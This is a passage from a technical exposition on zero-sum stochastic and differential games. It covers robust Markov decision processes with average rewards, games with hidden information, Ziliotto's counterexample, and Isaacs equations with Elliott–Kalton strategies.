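The payoff for endless play also matters in that game. An investor who never reserves gets 0, so the repetition is a $\mu$. If the cap on the price stayed at 10 dollars, he could wait until the price was at least 9 and certain to rise. McIver and Morgan point out that this happens eventually with probability 1, so he would lose nothing by waiting. In the actual game the cap falls, which has the effect of a discount. His best move also depends on his goal. With an opening price of 6 dollars and an even chance of a rise, he should reserve at once to maximise the expected sale price,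 but wait to maximise the probability of selling for at least 6.

Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman proved in 1969 that both players also have optimal deterministic stationary strategies for long-run average payoffs in alternating games with finitely many states and actions. The difficulties of the Big Match therefore come from simultaneous moves.

### Average rewards when the adversary keeps one rule

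In a robust Markov decision process, learning does not lower the long-run average reward. In the three-state example from the last section, the controller had to risk one reward to find out which rule was in force. A single reward does not affect a long-run average, so the lower and upper committed values are now both 1/2.

Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, turn this observation into a general test. As before, $Q$ is the controller's set of distributions over actions, and the adversary chooses separately at each state $s$ from a set $\mathcal P_s$. The step-by-step equation becomes

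$$u(s)+\alpha=\sup_{x\in Q}\;\inf_{p\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a x(a)\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid a)\,u(s')\Big].$$

The number $\alpha$, called the gain, is the average reward per round, and $u(s)$ measures the advantage of starting in $s$. The equation still holds if a constant is added to $u$. Let $\alpha^*$ be the gain that solves this equation and $\alpha'$ the gain that solves the swapped equation, in which the infimum comes before the supremum.

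If the first equation has a solution, the controller's guarantee from every starting state is $\alpha^*$ whenever the adversary may use the full history, and also when both players are stationary. In the remaining case, where a controller with memory faces a static adversary, the controller's guarantee is $\alpha'$ under the conditions below.

Wang and Si use the version of the three-state game that pays 1 in the good state and $-1$ in the bad state. The solutions are as follows.

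| | Gain | $u(\text{start})$ | $u(\text{good})$ | $u(\text{bad})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original equation | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Swapped equation | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | −3/2 |

A stationary controller's best strategy is to toss a coin at every visit to the start, which gives an average of 0. A controller with memory learns the rule from its first transition, as before, and averages 1/2. Knowing the rule in advance would not raise that average, so the order of commitment does not matter for this controller, but the original step-by-step equation still gives the wrong number.

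The controller can learn the adversary's rule without losing reward in the long run only if it can recover from its experiments. Suppose its first choice between two doors decided forever whether it earned 1 or 0. It would learn the rule too late and could secure only 1/2, by tossing a coin, while a controller that already knew the rule would get 1. Wang and Si exclude such cases by requiring the adversary to be weakly communicating. Under every fixed rule the adversary may use, there must be a group of states in which the controller can get from any state to any other with positive probability. Play must eventually leave all other states for good, whatever stationary strategy the controller uses.

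They illustrate the condition with one server and two queues, each with room for two customers. At most one customer joins each queue per round. If the server attends to only one queue, that queue ends up empty and the other full. Bad decisions can thus lead to quite different long-run behaviour, but the server can undo their effect by switching queues. The state with both queues full never recurs, because the server always removes a customer from one of them.

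The full result concerns a static adversary and assumes the following.

- There are finitely many states and actions, the adversary chooses separately at each state, and $Q$ and every $\mathcal P_s$ are compact.
- The controller may play any single action with certainty.
- The adversary is weakly communicating, and so is the controller, which means that the same condition holds with the roles exchanged.

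Then both equations have solutions, and the controller gains exactly $\alpha'-\alpha^*$ by using memory. Stationary strategies are as good as any if and only if $\alpha'=\alpha^*$, whether or not the functions $u$ agree.

Without discounting, a solution of the swapped equation solves the original one if either of the two conditions that guaranteed success in the discounted test holds. In the example, if the adversary can also use mixtures of its two rules, its sets become convex and $\alpha'$ falls to 0.

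Before using the test, we must check that a single gain for all states makes sense. Wang and Si prove that the original equation has a solution exactly when the difference between the largest and smallest discounted values stays bounded as $\gamma$ varies. In the Big Match this difference is $1/(1-\gamma)$, because one frozen state earns 1 in every round and the other earns 0. This difference grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the equation has no solution.

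### How simple a strategy can be against a stationary opponent

The Big Match needs a different approach because a controller that tries top cannot undo the result. Grand-Clément and Vieille ask how complicated a strategy must be if it only has to work against stationary opponents. They look for a single strategy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the discounted value, rescaled to an average, for every discount factor close enough to 1.

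In the Big Match itself, tossing a coin for the first move and playing bottom afterwards is enough, as the last section described. Now give the adversary a third action, "neutral", which pays 1/2 and lets play continue whatever the controller does. The value is still 1/2. Suppose the adversary plays neutral with probability $q<1$ and otherwise always chooses the same one of its other two actions. Let $K$ be the number of times the controller would play top if play went on forever, and suppose its choices ignore the adversary's. Play stays open with probability $\mathbb E[q^K]$, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the controller's payoff approaches

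$$\text{otherwise right:}\quad \mathbb E[q^K]\Big(1-\frac q2\Big),\qquad\quad \text{otherwise left:}\quad 1-\mathbb E[q^K]\Big(1-\frac q2\Big).$$

These add up to 1, so the controller secures 1/2 only if both equal 1/2, which means that

$$\mathbb E[q^K]=\frac{1}{2-q}\qquad\text{for every } q<1.$$

Under the old strategy, $K$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For $q=\tfrac12$ the two payoffs are then 9/16 and 7/16, so the strategy no longer secures 1/2. The equation holds if $K=n$ has probability $1/2^{n+1}$ for $n=0,1,2,\dots$. The controller can produce this distribution by tossing a coin before every round, playing top as long as it comes up heads, and playing bottom forever after the first tails. This strategy is the machine with two internal states mentioned earlier.

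A Markov strategy cannot produce this distribution. It decides whether to play top independently in each round, and the number of independent events that occur never has a variance greater than its mean. This distribution has mean 1 and variance 2. Grand-Clément and Vieille prove the stronger result that Markov strategies cannot come arbitrarily close to 1/2.

Their positive result covers games in which the state changes at most once. Each player has a set of dangerous actions, and play can end in a round exactly when both players choose a dangerous action. For every $\varepsilon>0$, a machine with two internal states is enough, and it can ignore the adversary's actions.

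A small change to the third action takes the game outside this class. Suppose that, whatever the controller plays, the action ends the game at once with a reward of 1/2 in every later round. The value is again 1/2, but a controller that ignores the adversary's actions can secure at most 1/3. Let $q$ now be the probability that such a controller would ever play top if the game never ended.

- If $q\ge\tfrac23$, the adversary always plays right, and the controller gets $1-q\le\tfrac13$.
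- If $q\le\tfrac13$, the adversary always plays left, and the controller gets $q\le\tfrac13$.
- If $q$ lies in between, the adversary plays right but ends the game with a tiny probability in each round. A controller that plays top will almost certainly do so before the end and get 0. Otherwise the game ends at 1/2. The controller therefore expects about $\tfrac12(1-q)$, which is less than $\tfrac13$.

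The Mertens–Neyman theorem still gives the controller a strategy that comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 in this game, but the strategy has to react to what the adversary does.

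## Players who do not see the whole state

Most of the results so far assume that both players see the current state and everything that has happened. In practice, a player may see only signals. For example, someone running a pump may hear it rattle without knowing whether it is worn.

In a noisy version of the guessing game, the adversary picks 1 or 2, and a display then shows the controller that number with probability 0.8 and the other number otherwise. The controller picks a number and gets 10 if it matches the adversary's. Its pick can depend only on the display, so it has four deterministic strategies.

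| Controller's strategy | Adversary picks 1 | Adversary picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Always pick 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Pick the number shown | 8 | 8 |
| Pick the other number | 2 | 2 |

The player can guarantee 8 by following the display, so $\underline V\ge8$. If the adversary tosses a fair coin, the display is right with probability 0.8 whatever it shows, so no reply matches with higher probability, and $\overline V\le8$. Since $\underline V\le\overline V$, the value is 8. The value would be 5 with no display and 10 with a perfect one.

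The formula $\min_b\max_a u(a,b)$ still gives 10, because it lets the controller choose a separate reply to each of the adversary's numbers. The true history at the controller's move consists of the adversary's number and the number shown. There are four such histories with two possible replies at each, so a complete family would contain $2^4=16$ deterministic strategies. The controller has only the four that depend only on the number shown, which form a complete family of functions of the display but not of the true history.

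The correct nested formula therefore has one maximum for each number shown. If the adversary picks 1 with probability $p$, the controller can get

$$10\max\{0.8p,\;0.2(1-p)\}+10\max\{0.2p,\;0.8(1-p)\},$$

where the first term covers a display of 1 and the second a display of 2. This equals 8 for every $p$ from 0.2 to 0.8 and is larger outside that range. The adversary has to randomise here even though the players take turns. If it had to pick a number deterministically, the upper committed value would be 10, because a controller that knew the number could ignore the display.

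### A shared belief as the state

The step-by-step method is easiest to repair when both players have the same information. They then assign the same probabilities to the possible hidden states, and we can use this shared belief as a new state that both know.

Suppose neither player can see whether the two-round pump is worn. In the second round, the controller may also hire a replacement that earns 1.6 under any load. Let $\theta$ be the probability that the pump is sound at the start of that round. Running it fast earns at least $4\theta$ on average, so the round is worth $\max\{4\theta,1.6\}$. After a fast first round under a heavy load, $\theta=\tfrac14$, so the controller should hire the replacement. Running fast at the start is therefore worth $4+\tfrac12\cdot1.6=4.8$, while running slowly is worth $3+\tfrac12\cdot4=5$.

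If the players could see the pump's condition, the controller would replace the pump only when it was worn. After a fast round under a heavy load, the second round would be worth $\tfrac14\cdot4+\tfrac34\cdot1.6=2.2$ instead of 1.6, and running fast at the start would be worth 5.1. Running fast is therefore the best first move in a backward calculation that uses the true state. But a controller that cannot see the pump's condition secures only 4.8 by running fast at the start, when it could have secured 5.

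In the general version, both players see the actions $a$ and $b$ and a public signal $z$. (If they see the rewards, these are part of the signal.) Let $p(s',z\mid s,a,b)$ be the probability of the next state and signal together. Bayes' rule turns the belief $\theta$ into

$$\theta'(s')=\frac{\sum_s\theta(s)\,p(s',z\mid s,a,b)}{\sum_{s''}\sum_s\theta(s)\,p(s'',z\mid s,a,b)}.$$

The denominator is the probability of the signal. The players' strategies do not appear in the formula, because both players have seen the actions. Ziliotto (2016), in *Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, uses this reduction for games with finitely many states, actions and signals. With discounting, the value is the only continuous solution of

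$$V(\theta)=\operatorname{val}\Big[\sum_s\theta(s)\,r(s,a,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\,V(\theta')\Big]_{a,b}.$$

This is Shapley's equation with beliefs in place of states. The original game and the belief game have the same value, and optimal strategies in one give optimal strategies in the other.

### When each player knows something the other does not

A less even display makes beliefs harder to calculate. Suppose it always shows 1 when the adversary has picked 1, but shows 2 only 60% of the time when the adversary has picked 2. A display of 2 now reveals the number. After a display of 1, the probability that the number really is 1 is

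$$\frac{p}{p+0.4(1-p)},$$

which depends on $p$. The controller cannot work out this belief from what it has seen, because $p$ is part of the adversary's strategy.

The game still has a value, $50/7\approx7.14$. The controller can guarantee it by picking 2 after a display of 2 and picking 1 with probability 5/7 after a display of 1. It then matches with probability 5/7 when the number is 1 and $0.6+0.4\cdot\tfrac27=\tfrac57$ when the number is 2. The adversary can hold the controller to this value with $p=2/7$, which makes both numbers equally likely after a display of 1.

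In a longer game, the adversary would also have to reason about what the display had shown, and each player would have to reason about the other's reasoning. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) therefore distinguishes a public belief, based on what all players know, from each player's private belief. It assumes that the public belief does not depend on the players' strategies, which is false in many games, including some where the players learn each other's observations and actions two steps later.

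To avoid reasoning about reasoning, we can imagine each player has a coordinator who sees only the common information. At each step, the coordinator issues a prescription, a rule that gives a distribution over actions for every piece of private information the player might have. An example is "pick 2 after a 2, and pick 1 with probability 5/7 after a 1." *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes how this turns a zero-sum game with public observations into one with perfect information, whose states are public beliefs and whose actions are prescriptions.

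### Kartik and Nayyar's dynamic program

In *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, Kartik and Nayyar (2019) use prescriptions without assuming that beliefs are independent of strategies. Their games have finitely many steps, states, actions and observations. The players never lose common information, and each player's new private information depends only on its old private information, its action and the latest observations.

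They let both coordinators see all past prescriptions. Let $\theta$ be the coordinators' belief about the state and both players' private information. Since they know the prescriptions, they can update $\theta$ by Bayes' rule without knowing the strategies behind them. Write $x$ for the controller's prescription, $y$ for the adversary's and $r_t(\theta,x,y)$ for the expected reward in round $t$. Starting from 0 after the last round, we calculate

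$$\underline W_t(\theta)=\max_x\min_y\big[r_t(\theta,x,y)+\mathbb E\,\underline W_{t+1}(\theta')\big],$$

$$\overline W_t(\theta)=\min_y\max_x\big[r_t(\theta,x,y)+\mathbb E\,\overline W_{t+1}(\theta')\big].$$

Averaged over the initial belief, these give the lower and upper committed values of the expanded game, $\underline W$ and $\overline W$. Kartik and Nayyar prove that

$$\underline V\;\le\;\underline W\;\le\;\overline W\;\le\;\overline V.$$

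To see why $\overline W\le\overline V$, suppose the adversary commits to a strategy from the original game, which ignores past prescriptions. A controller that knows this strategy can work out all past prescriptions from the common information, so seeing them does not help it, and its best reply earns the same in both games. But the adversary has more strategies to choose from in the expanded game, so it may be able to hold the controller to a lower payoff. Exchanging the players' roles gives $\underline V\le\underline W$.

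If the original game has a value, as it always does when both players have perfect recall, all four numbers are equal and either program computes that value. If it has no value, $\underline W$ is only an upper bound on what the controller can guarantee.

This bound can be misleading. In the writing game, the forgetful controller has to write the adversary's number twice without seeing it. In the expanded game, the controller's coordinator sees the probabilities with which the adversary picked the number, so it can prescribe the likelier number both times. The adversary does best by picking with a fair coin, and both programs return 5, but the real controller can guarantee only 2.5. Equal results from the two programs therefore do not prove that the game has a value, and we have to check perfect recall separately.

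A strategy the program produces may also be impossible to use, because it can depend on the opponent's past prescriptions, which a real player does not see. There is an exception when one player, say the adversary, knows the state and everything the other knows. Kartik and Nayyar show that the belief then needs to cover only the state and that updating it requires only the adversary's own prescriptions, so the adversary can track the belief and read off an optimal strategy. The value is also a convex, piecewise linear function of the belief, which makes it easier to approximate.

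*Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra, 2021) extends the bounds to games between two teams whose members have different information.

### An adversary that chooses before seeing the state

Sometimes only the adversary lacks information. In Grand-Clément's small example with guarantees of 5/16 and 3/10, a fair coin picks state 0 or state 1, and the controller sees the result. In each round, the adversary picks one of two transition rules without seeing the current state.

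| | State 0, action 1 | State 0, action 2 | State 1, either action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | good end | bad end | bad end |
| Second rule | bad end | good end | go to state 0 |

Reaching the good end pays 1, nothing else pays, and $\gamma=\tfrac12$.

As before, any play that continues is in state 0 in the second round, where the controller tosses a coin and wins with probability 1/2. In the first round, suppose it plays action 1 in state 0 with probability $z$. The first rule gives it $z/2$. The second gives it $(1-z)/2$ from state 0, plus $\tfrac12\cdot\gamma\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac18$ from state 1. The guarantee is

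$$\max_z\min\Big\{\frac z2,\;\frac{1-z}2+\frac18\Big\}=\frac5{16},$$

with $z=\tfrac58$.

A stationary controller has to use the same probability $x$ in both rounds. Grand-Clément's equation for the adversary's best reply to a stationary strategy $\sigma$ is

$$w(\theta)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\sum_s\theta(s)\sum_a\sigma(a\mid s)\big[r_P(s,a)+\gamma\,w(P(s,a))\big],$$

where $r_P(s,a)$ is the expected reward under rule $P$, and $P(s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state, which is also the adversary's next belief. If the adversary knows that play is in state 0, then $w=\min\{x,1-x\}$. At the start,

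$$w=\min\Big\{\frac x2,\;\frac{1-x}2+\frac14\min\{x,1-x\}\Big\}.$$

This is largest at $x=\tfrac35$, where it equals 3/10. The controller loses 1/80 by not varying its rule.

Changing what the adversary knows has a larger effect.

| The adversary | Controller's guarantee |
|---|---|
| sees the state and the action before choosing | 0 |
| sees the state before choosing | 1/4 |
| chooses before seeing the state | 5/16 |
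| keeps one rule throughout | 3/8 |

An adversary that sees the state uses the first rule in state 1, so the controller can win only from state 0, by tossing a coin. If the adversary instead keeps a single rule, play continues only when that rule is the second one. The controller then knows the rule and wins for certain with action 2, so in the opening round it can guard even more against the first rule by playing action 1 with probability 3/4.

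### Hidden states and unknown probabilities

In a robust partially observed problem, the controller sees only signals of the state and does not know the transition probabilities. Bovy and colleagues treat these problems as games against nature. Whether nature is static or dynamic does not matter when states are visible and nature chooses separately for each state and action, but it can matter when states are hidden, even if only one probability is unknown and it is used at most once during play.

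In one example, both players see a light that is bright or dim with equal probability. If it is bright, play is in state $u$. If it is dim, play is in $u$ or $v$ with equal probability, and neither player sees which. From $u$, play moves left with an unknown probability $p$ and right otherwise. From $v$, it always moves left. The controller then guesses the direction without seeing it, and gets 10 if the guess is right.

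A dynamic adversary can let $p$ depend on the light. It sets $p=\tfrac12$ after a bright light and $p=0$ after a dim one. Left and right are then equally likely in both cases, and the controller gets 5. A static adversary has to use the same $p$ in both cases, so it must compromise. Its best choice is $p=\tfrac12$, which gives the controller

$$10\Big(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\Big)=6.25.$$

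The controller can secure 6.25 by always guessing left after a dim light and guessing left with probability 1/4 after a bright one. But this strategy guarantees only 3.75 against a dynamic adversary, which would set $p=1$ after a bright light and $p=0$ after a dim one.

The argument for visible states relied on the controller not needing memory. Here the controller has to remember the light, because the light gives information about the hidden state. In a larger example by Bovy and colleagues, with two unknown probabilities, the controller secures $66\tfrac23$ if nature fixes both at the start and $65\tfrac12$ if nature may choose again. The same strategy is optimal for the controller in both cases, but nature gains by using earlier observations.

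They also allow cases in between, in which a choice becomes permanent during play. For example, a city may try different places for its drone monitors and fix their positions once it observes a drone in a no-fly zone.

The controller's payoff also depends on whether nature sees its action. In another of their examples, one action yields 300 with probability $p$ and the other yields 300 with probability $1-p$, where $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action, it makes success as unlikely as possible, and the controller's expected payoff is 30. If nature chooses first, it picks $p=\tfrac12$, and the expected payoff is 150. The controller does not see $p$ even when nature chooses first, so this case is equivalent to simultaneous moves.

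For games of finite length, Bovy and colleagues prove that the lower and upper committed values are equal under each of these timings. They leave the case of endless discounted games open. The timing still has to match the application. One earlier method they reviewed was meant for a single model that is fixed but unknown, yet its algorithm solved the problem in which nature chooses again at every step.

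### Ziliotto's counterexample

Mertens and Neyman's theorem for endless games assumes finitely many states, but players can have infinitely many possible beliefs about a few hidden states. Ziliotto constructed a seven-state game in which the discounted values, rescaled to averages, do not converge as $\gamma$ approaches 1, even though the players have the same information, take turns and see the rewards.

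The game has two sides, with a payoff of 1 in every round on one side and 0 on the other. The controller wants to leave the 0 side, and the adversary wants to leave the 1 side. On each side, only the player who wants to leave has a choice, which is to wait or to quit. Quitting moves play to the other side, except in three hidden states (one on the 0 side and two on the 1 side), where it traps play on the current side forever.

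Waiting reduces the danger. In each round of waiting, both players see a favourable or an unfavourable signal with equal probability. After $n$ favourable signals in a row, the controller can quit with a risk $r=2^{-n}$ of being trapped. An unfavourable signal means that it has to start again, so reaching this risk takes $2^{n+1}-2$ rounds on average, or about $2/r$. The adversary faces the same trade-off, except that its risk falls only after every second favourable signal. The controller can therefore choose among the risks $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac18,\dots$ and the adversary only among $1,\tfrac14,\tfrac1{16},\dots$

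Let $\lambda=1-\gamma$. When $\lambda$ is small, a visit to the losing side costs a player about

$$r+\frac{2\lambda}r$$

of the total weight of the game. The first term is the risk of staying there forever and the second is the time spent waiting. The sum is smallest at $r=\sqrt{2\lambda}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{2\lambda}$. At twice or half this risk, it is $2.5\sqrt{2\lambda}$. Since visits to the two sides alternate, the controller's average reward is close to

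$$\frac{\text{adversary's cost}}{\text{adversary's cost}+\text{controller's cost}}.$$

If $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ is a power of 1/4, both players can choose the ideal risk and the value is close to 1/2. If $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ is half a power of 1/4, only the controller can choose the ideal risk, and the adversary has to take twice or half of it. The value is then close to $2.5/(2.5+2)=5/9$. Both cases keep recurring as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the values have no limit.

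For each fixed $\gamma$, the order of commitment does not matter, and both players have optimal deterministic strategies that depend only on the shared belief. The order does matter when one strategy has to work for every $\gamma$ close to 1. The controller can then guarantee at most 1/2, while the adversary cannot hold the controller's payoff below 5/9, which leaves a gap of at least 1/18. Ziliotto also constructed a variant in which the average values of the $n$-round games do not converge either, and another in which the players see only each other's actions.

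In a further variant, the adversary sees the state and the controller does not, and the discounted values still have no limit. Full information for one player therefore does not guarantee a limit, but *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller* (Renault, 2018) proves that it does if that player also controls how the state changes. In the games it studies, one player knows the state and the other's signals, and the other player's actions affect neither the next state nor those signals. The less informed player's belief serves as the new state, and for every $\varepsilon>0$ each player has a strategy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the same value in all sufficiently long games.

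Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*, give a condition for games in which both players see the same signals. Roughly, after enough rounds the shared belief must have a good chance of coming close to one fixed belief, whatever the initial belief was and however the players act. Ziliotto's game does not meet this condition because a belief that starts in one trap never approaches one that starts in the other. When the condition holds, a single value again works for all sufficiently long games. An algorithm can approximate this value by replacing the beliefs with a finite grid and solving the resulting stochastic game, but no algorithm can compute it exactly in every such game.

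## Shrinking the steps to continuous time

Seeing the opponent's move before choosing one's own matters less if the opponent can respond a moment later, so in some games the second mover's advantage vanishes as the steps become very short.

Suppose two boats start side by side on a line. The controller sets the velocity $u$ of one and the adversary sets the velocity $v$ of the other, both between $-1$ and 1. The controller's payoff is the distance between the boats at time 1. The players choose their velocities in $n$ time steps of equal length. If the adversary sees $u$ before choosing $v$ in each step, it copies $u$ and the distance stays 0.

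If the controller sees $v$ first, the value is $1/n$. Let $x$ be the position of the controller's boat relative to the other. With one step left, the controller gets $|x-v/n|+1/n$ by moving away, and the adversary's best $v$ reduces this to $\max\{|x|,1/n\}$. Repeating the calculation with this function in place of $|x|$ gives the same function, so earlier steps add nothing. The advantage of moving second is $1/n$, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows.

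In the next example the advantage never shrinks. A state starts at 0 and follows

$$dX_s=|u_s-v_s|\,ds+dB_s$$

from time 0 to time 1, with $u$ and $v$ again between $-1$ and 1. Here $B$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random noise with mean zero. The controller maximises the expected final state, which equals the expected total drift.

If the adversary sees $u$ in each step, it sets $v=u$ and the value is 0. If the controller sees $v$, it picks whichever of $-1$ and 1 is farther from $v$ and gets a drift of $1+|v|$. The adversary's best choice is then $v=0$, so the controller gains $1/n$ in each of the $n$ steps and the value is 1 for every $n$.

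### The Hamiltonian

We can tell the two cases apart by looking at a single short step. Let the state have drift $b$ and noise strength $\sigma$, and let the controller earn rewards at rate $r$ and a final payoff $\Phi(X_T)$ at time $T$. All but $\Phi$ may depend on the time, the state and both actions. For a one-dimensional state, the Hamiltonian is

$$H(t,x,p,A,u,v)=r+b\,p+\tfrac12\sigma^2A,$$

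where $p$ and $A$ stand for the first and second derivatives of the value with respect to the state. If the value $V$ is smooth, the reward over a step of length $\delta$ plus the value at the end of the step has expectation

$$V+\delta\Big[\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+H\Big]$$

up to terms much smaller than $\delta$. Let $H^-=\max_u\min_vH$ and $H^+=\min_v\max_uH$. If the adversary moves second, the step-by-step equation sets $V$ equal to the max-min of this expression. Subtracting $V$ and dividing by $\delta$ gives, in the limit,

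$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+H^-\Big(t,x,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x},\frac{\partial^2V}{\partial x^2}\Big)=0,\qquad V(T,x)=\Phi(x).$$

If the controller moves second, $H^+$ replaces $H^-$. The equations with $H^-$ and $H^+$ are called the lower and upper Isaacs equations, after Rufus Isaacs, who began the study of such games in the early 1950s.

The two orders differ by about $\delta(H^+-H^-)$ in each step, and there are $T/\delta$ steps, so the total difference need not shrink with $\delta$. For the boats, $H=(u-v)p$ and both orders give 0. In the drift example with $p=1$, the noise term is the same for all actions, and the rest of $H$ gives 0 in the lower equation and 1 in the upper one. The solutions are $V=x$ and $V=x+1-t$, respectively.

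### Elliott–Kalton strategies

In continuous time there is no next step, so a player cannot wait for the opponent's move and then reply. If both players may react instantly, their rules can contradict each other. Suppose each picks $-1$ or 1, the controller copies the adversary, and the adversary does the opposite of the controller. No pair of actions satisfies both rules. If both players copy, two pairs satisfy the rules, and the rules do not determine which one occurs. Bernhard (2013), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, therefore describes both the strategies and the value of such a game as difficult to define.

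Fixed plans would avoid the contradiction, but the outcome would again depend on who commits first, as in the earlier sections. Suppose the boats' velocities had to be functions of time alone. If the adversary committed first, the controller could choose the better direction and end up at least 1 away. If the adversary committed second, it could copy the controller's plan and keep the distance at 0.

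In 1972 Robert Elliott and Nigel Kalton published a short paper, *Values in differential games*, and a longer memoir on the subject. In the approach named after them, one player chooses a control, which is an action for each moment that may depend on the noise so far, and the other reacts instantly. An Elliott–Kalton strategy for the adversary is a map $\beta$ from the controller's controls to the adversary's controls such that if $u$ and $u'$ agree up to time $s$, then so do $\beta(u)$ and $\beta(u')$. The adversary's action may therefore depend on the controller's past and present actions, but not on future ones. A strategy $\alpha$ for the controller is defined in the same way, with the roles exchanged.

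The lower and upper values are

$$V^-=\inf_\beta\sup_uJ(u,\beta(u)),\qquad V^+=\sup_\alpha\inf_vJ(\alpha(v),v).$$

The lower value begins with an infimum because the adversary commits to a complete set of replies, as in the reply law, and so keeps the advantage of moving second.

In the drift example, the strategy $\beta(u)=u$ makes the drift 0 against every control, and the drift is never negative, so $V^-=0$. For the upper value, the controller plays 1 when $v\le0$ and $-1$ when $v>0$. The drift under this strategy is at least 1, and it cannot exceed 1 when $v=0$, so $V^+=1$.

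In a game with noise, a control gives an action for every possible path of the noise, and the reacting player's strategy takes the opponent's whole control as its input. Buckdahn, Cardaliaguet and Quincampoix (2010), in *Some Recent Aspects of Differential Game Theory*, object that this player would have to know what the opponent would have done under noise that never occurred. They find it more natural to let a player respond only to the actions the opponent takes.

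We can also treat the players symmetrically by giving both strategies that react after a short delay. Any two such strategies determine the play, because we can work out the actions one short interval at a time. Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2014), in *Value in mixed strategies for zero-sum stochastic differential games without Isaacs condition*, recall that the sup-inf and inf-sup over these strategies solve the same lower and upper Isaacs equations, so the delay does not close the gap between the lower and upper values. In the drift example, an adversary who knows the controller's strategy can predict $u$ over the next short interval and copy it without seeing it.

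### The Isaacs condition

The Isaacs condition says that the maximum and minimum of the Hamiltonian can be swapped at every point:

$$H^-(t,x,p,A)=H^+(t,x,p,A)\qquad\text{for all }t,x,p,A.$$

The lower and upper equations are then the same. If that equation has only one solution, the lower and upper values are equal.

The condition holds whenever $H$ is the sum of a term that involves only $u$ and a term that involves only $v$, as in the boat example. By Sion's theorem, it also holds if the action sets are convex and compact and $H$ is continuous, concave in $u$ and convex in $v$. If the actions affect the strength of the noise, the condition has to be checked with the term $\tfrac12\sigma^2A$ included, for both positive and negative $A$. The drift example fails the condition at every $p\ne0$.

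The values may be equal even if the condition fails somewhere. Suppose the drift is $-u^2+2uv+v^2$, with the same action sets, noise and payoff as in the drift example. For $p=1$, both orders give 0, but for $p=-1$ they give $-1$ and 1. The function $V=x$ has slope 1 everywhere, so it solves both equations, and both values are 0 at the start. If the lower equation has a smooth solution, we can substitute its derivatives into $H^+$ to check whether the upper equation holds too, much like the test with the swapped Bellman equation for robust Markov decision processes.

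### What Fleming and Souganidis proved

Wendell Fleming and Panagiotis Souganidis proved in 1989 that two-player zero-sum stochastic differential games have a value under the Isaacs condition. In their setting, one player uses an Elliott–Kalton strategy and the other uses a control.

Value functions can have kinks where the derivatives in the Isaacs equation do not exist. For example, the boats' value is $|x|$. The theorem therefore uses viscosity solutions, which Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced in the 1980s. Such a solution $V$ need not be differentiable. Wherever a smooth function $w$ touches $V$ from above, $w$ must satisfy

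$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial t}+H\ge0,$$

with the derivatives of $w$ inserted into $H$. Where $w$ touches $V$ from below, the inequality is reversed.

Fleming and Souganidis combined discrete approximations with a comparison principle. In *Mixed Strategies for Deterministic Differential Games* (2017), Fleming and Hernández–Hernández use the same kind of argument for games without noise.

1. Divide the time into steps and compute the value $V_\delta$ of the discrete game backwards. As the steps shrink, bounds on how fast these values can change ensure that some sequence of them converges to a function $V$.
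2. Suppose a smooth $w$ touches $V$ from above at some point. For small steps, $V_\delta-w$ has a local maximum at a nearby point. In the one-step equation there, replacing $V_\delta$ by $w$ can only raise the value of the next position relative to the present one. Hence $w$ now is at most the value of the one-step game that ends with $w$.
3. Subtract $w$ from both sides, divide by the length of the step and let it tend to 0. This gives the required inequality. The argument for functions that touch from below is the same with the signs reversed.
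4. The comparison principle says that a function satisfying the first inequality cannot exceed one satisfying the second if it does not exceed it at the final time. There is therefore only one solution, and every convergent sequence has the same limit.

The comparison principle also shows that $V^-\le V^+$ without the Isaacs condition, because $H^-\le H^+$.

In games with noise, measurable selection makes it harder to show that the continuous-time values satisfy a step-by-step equation. *On Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Games* (2011) proves this equation with a covering argument instead of discrete approximation, and extends the results of Fleming and Souganidis to unbounded controls.

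### Randomising when the condition fails

If the players choose simultaneously and may randomise, we replace the actions in the Hamiltonian by distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ and average:

$$H(t,x,p,A,\mu,\nu)=\int\!\!\int H(t,x,p,A,u,v)\,\mu(du)\,\nu(dv).$$

This is linear in each distribution, so if the action sets are compact and $H$ is continuous, the maximum over $\mu$ and the minimum over $\nu$ can be swapped.

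In the drift example, the controller can draw $u=-1$ or $u=1$ with equal probability. Whatever $v$ is, the expected drift is

$$\tfrac12(1+v)+\tfrac12(1-v)=1.$$

The adversary can hold the drift to 1 by playing $v=0$, so the value is 1. The controller gets as much by randomising as it would by seeing $v$. The adversary does not need to randomise because the drift is convex in $v$.

The randomised value may also lie strictly between the other two. Fleming and Hernández–Hernández consider a drift of $uv$ when both players choose $-1$ or 1. If the payoff is the final state at time 1, starting from 0, the value is $-1$ when the adversary replies to $u$, 1 when the controller replies to $v$, and 0 when both toss coins. (They print 0 for the Hamiltonian in which the maximiser replies; it should be $|p|$.)

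If the payoff is instead the final distance from 0, both players should still toss a fair coin at each of the $n$ steps, and the state moves $1/n$ to the left or right with equal probability. The value is therefore the average final distance of a random walk from its start, which is 1 for one step, 0.375 for four, about 0.080 for 100 and about 0.008 for 10,000. The value tends to 0 as $n$ grows because the random moves average out.

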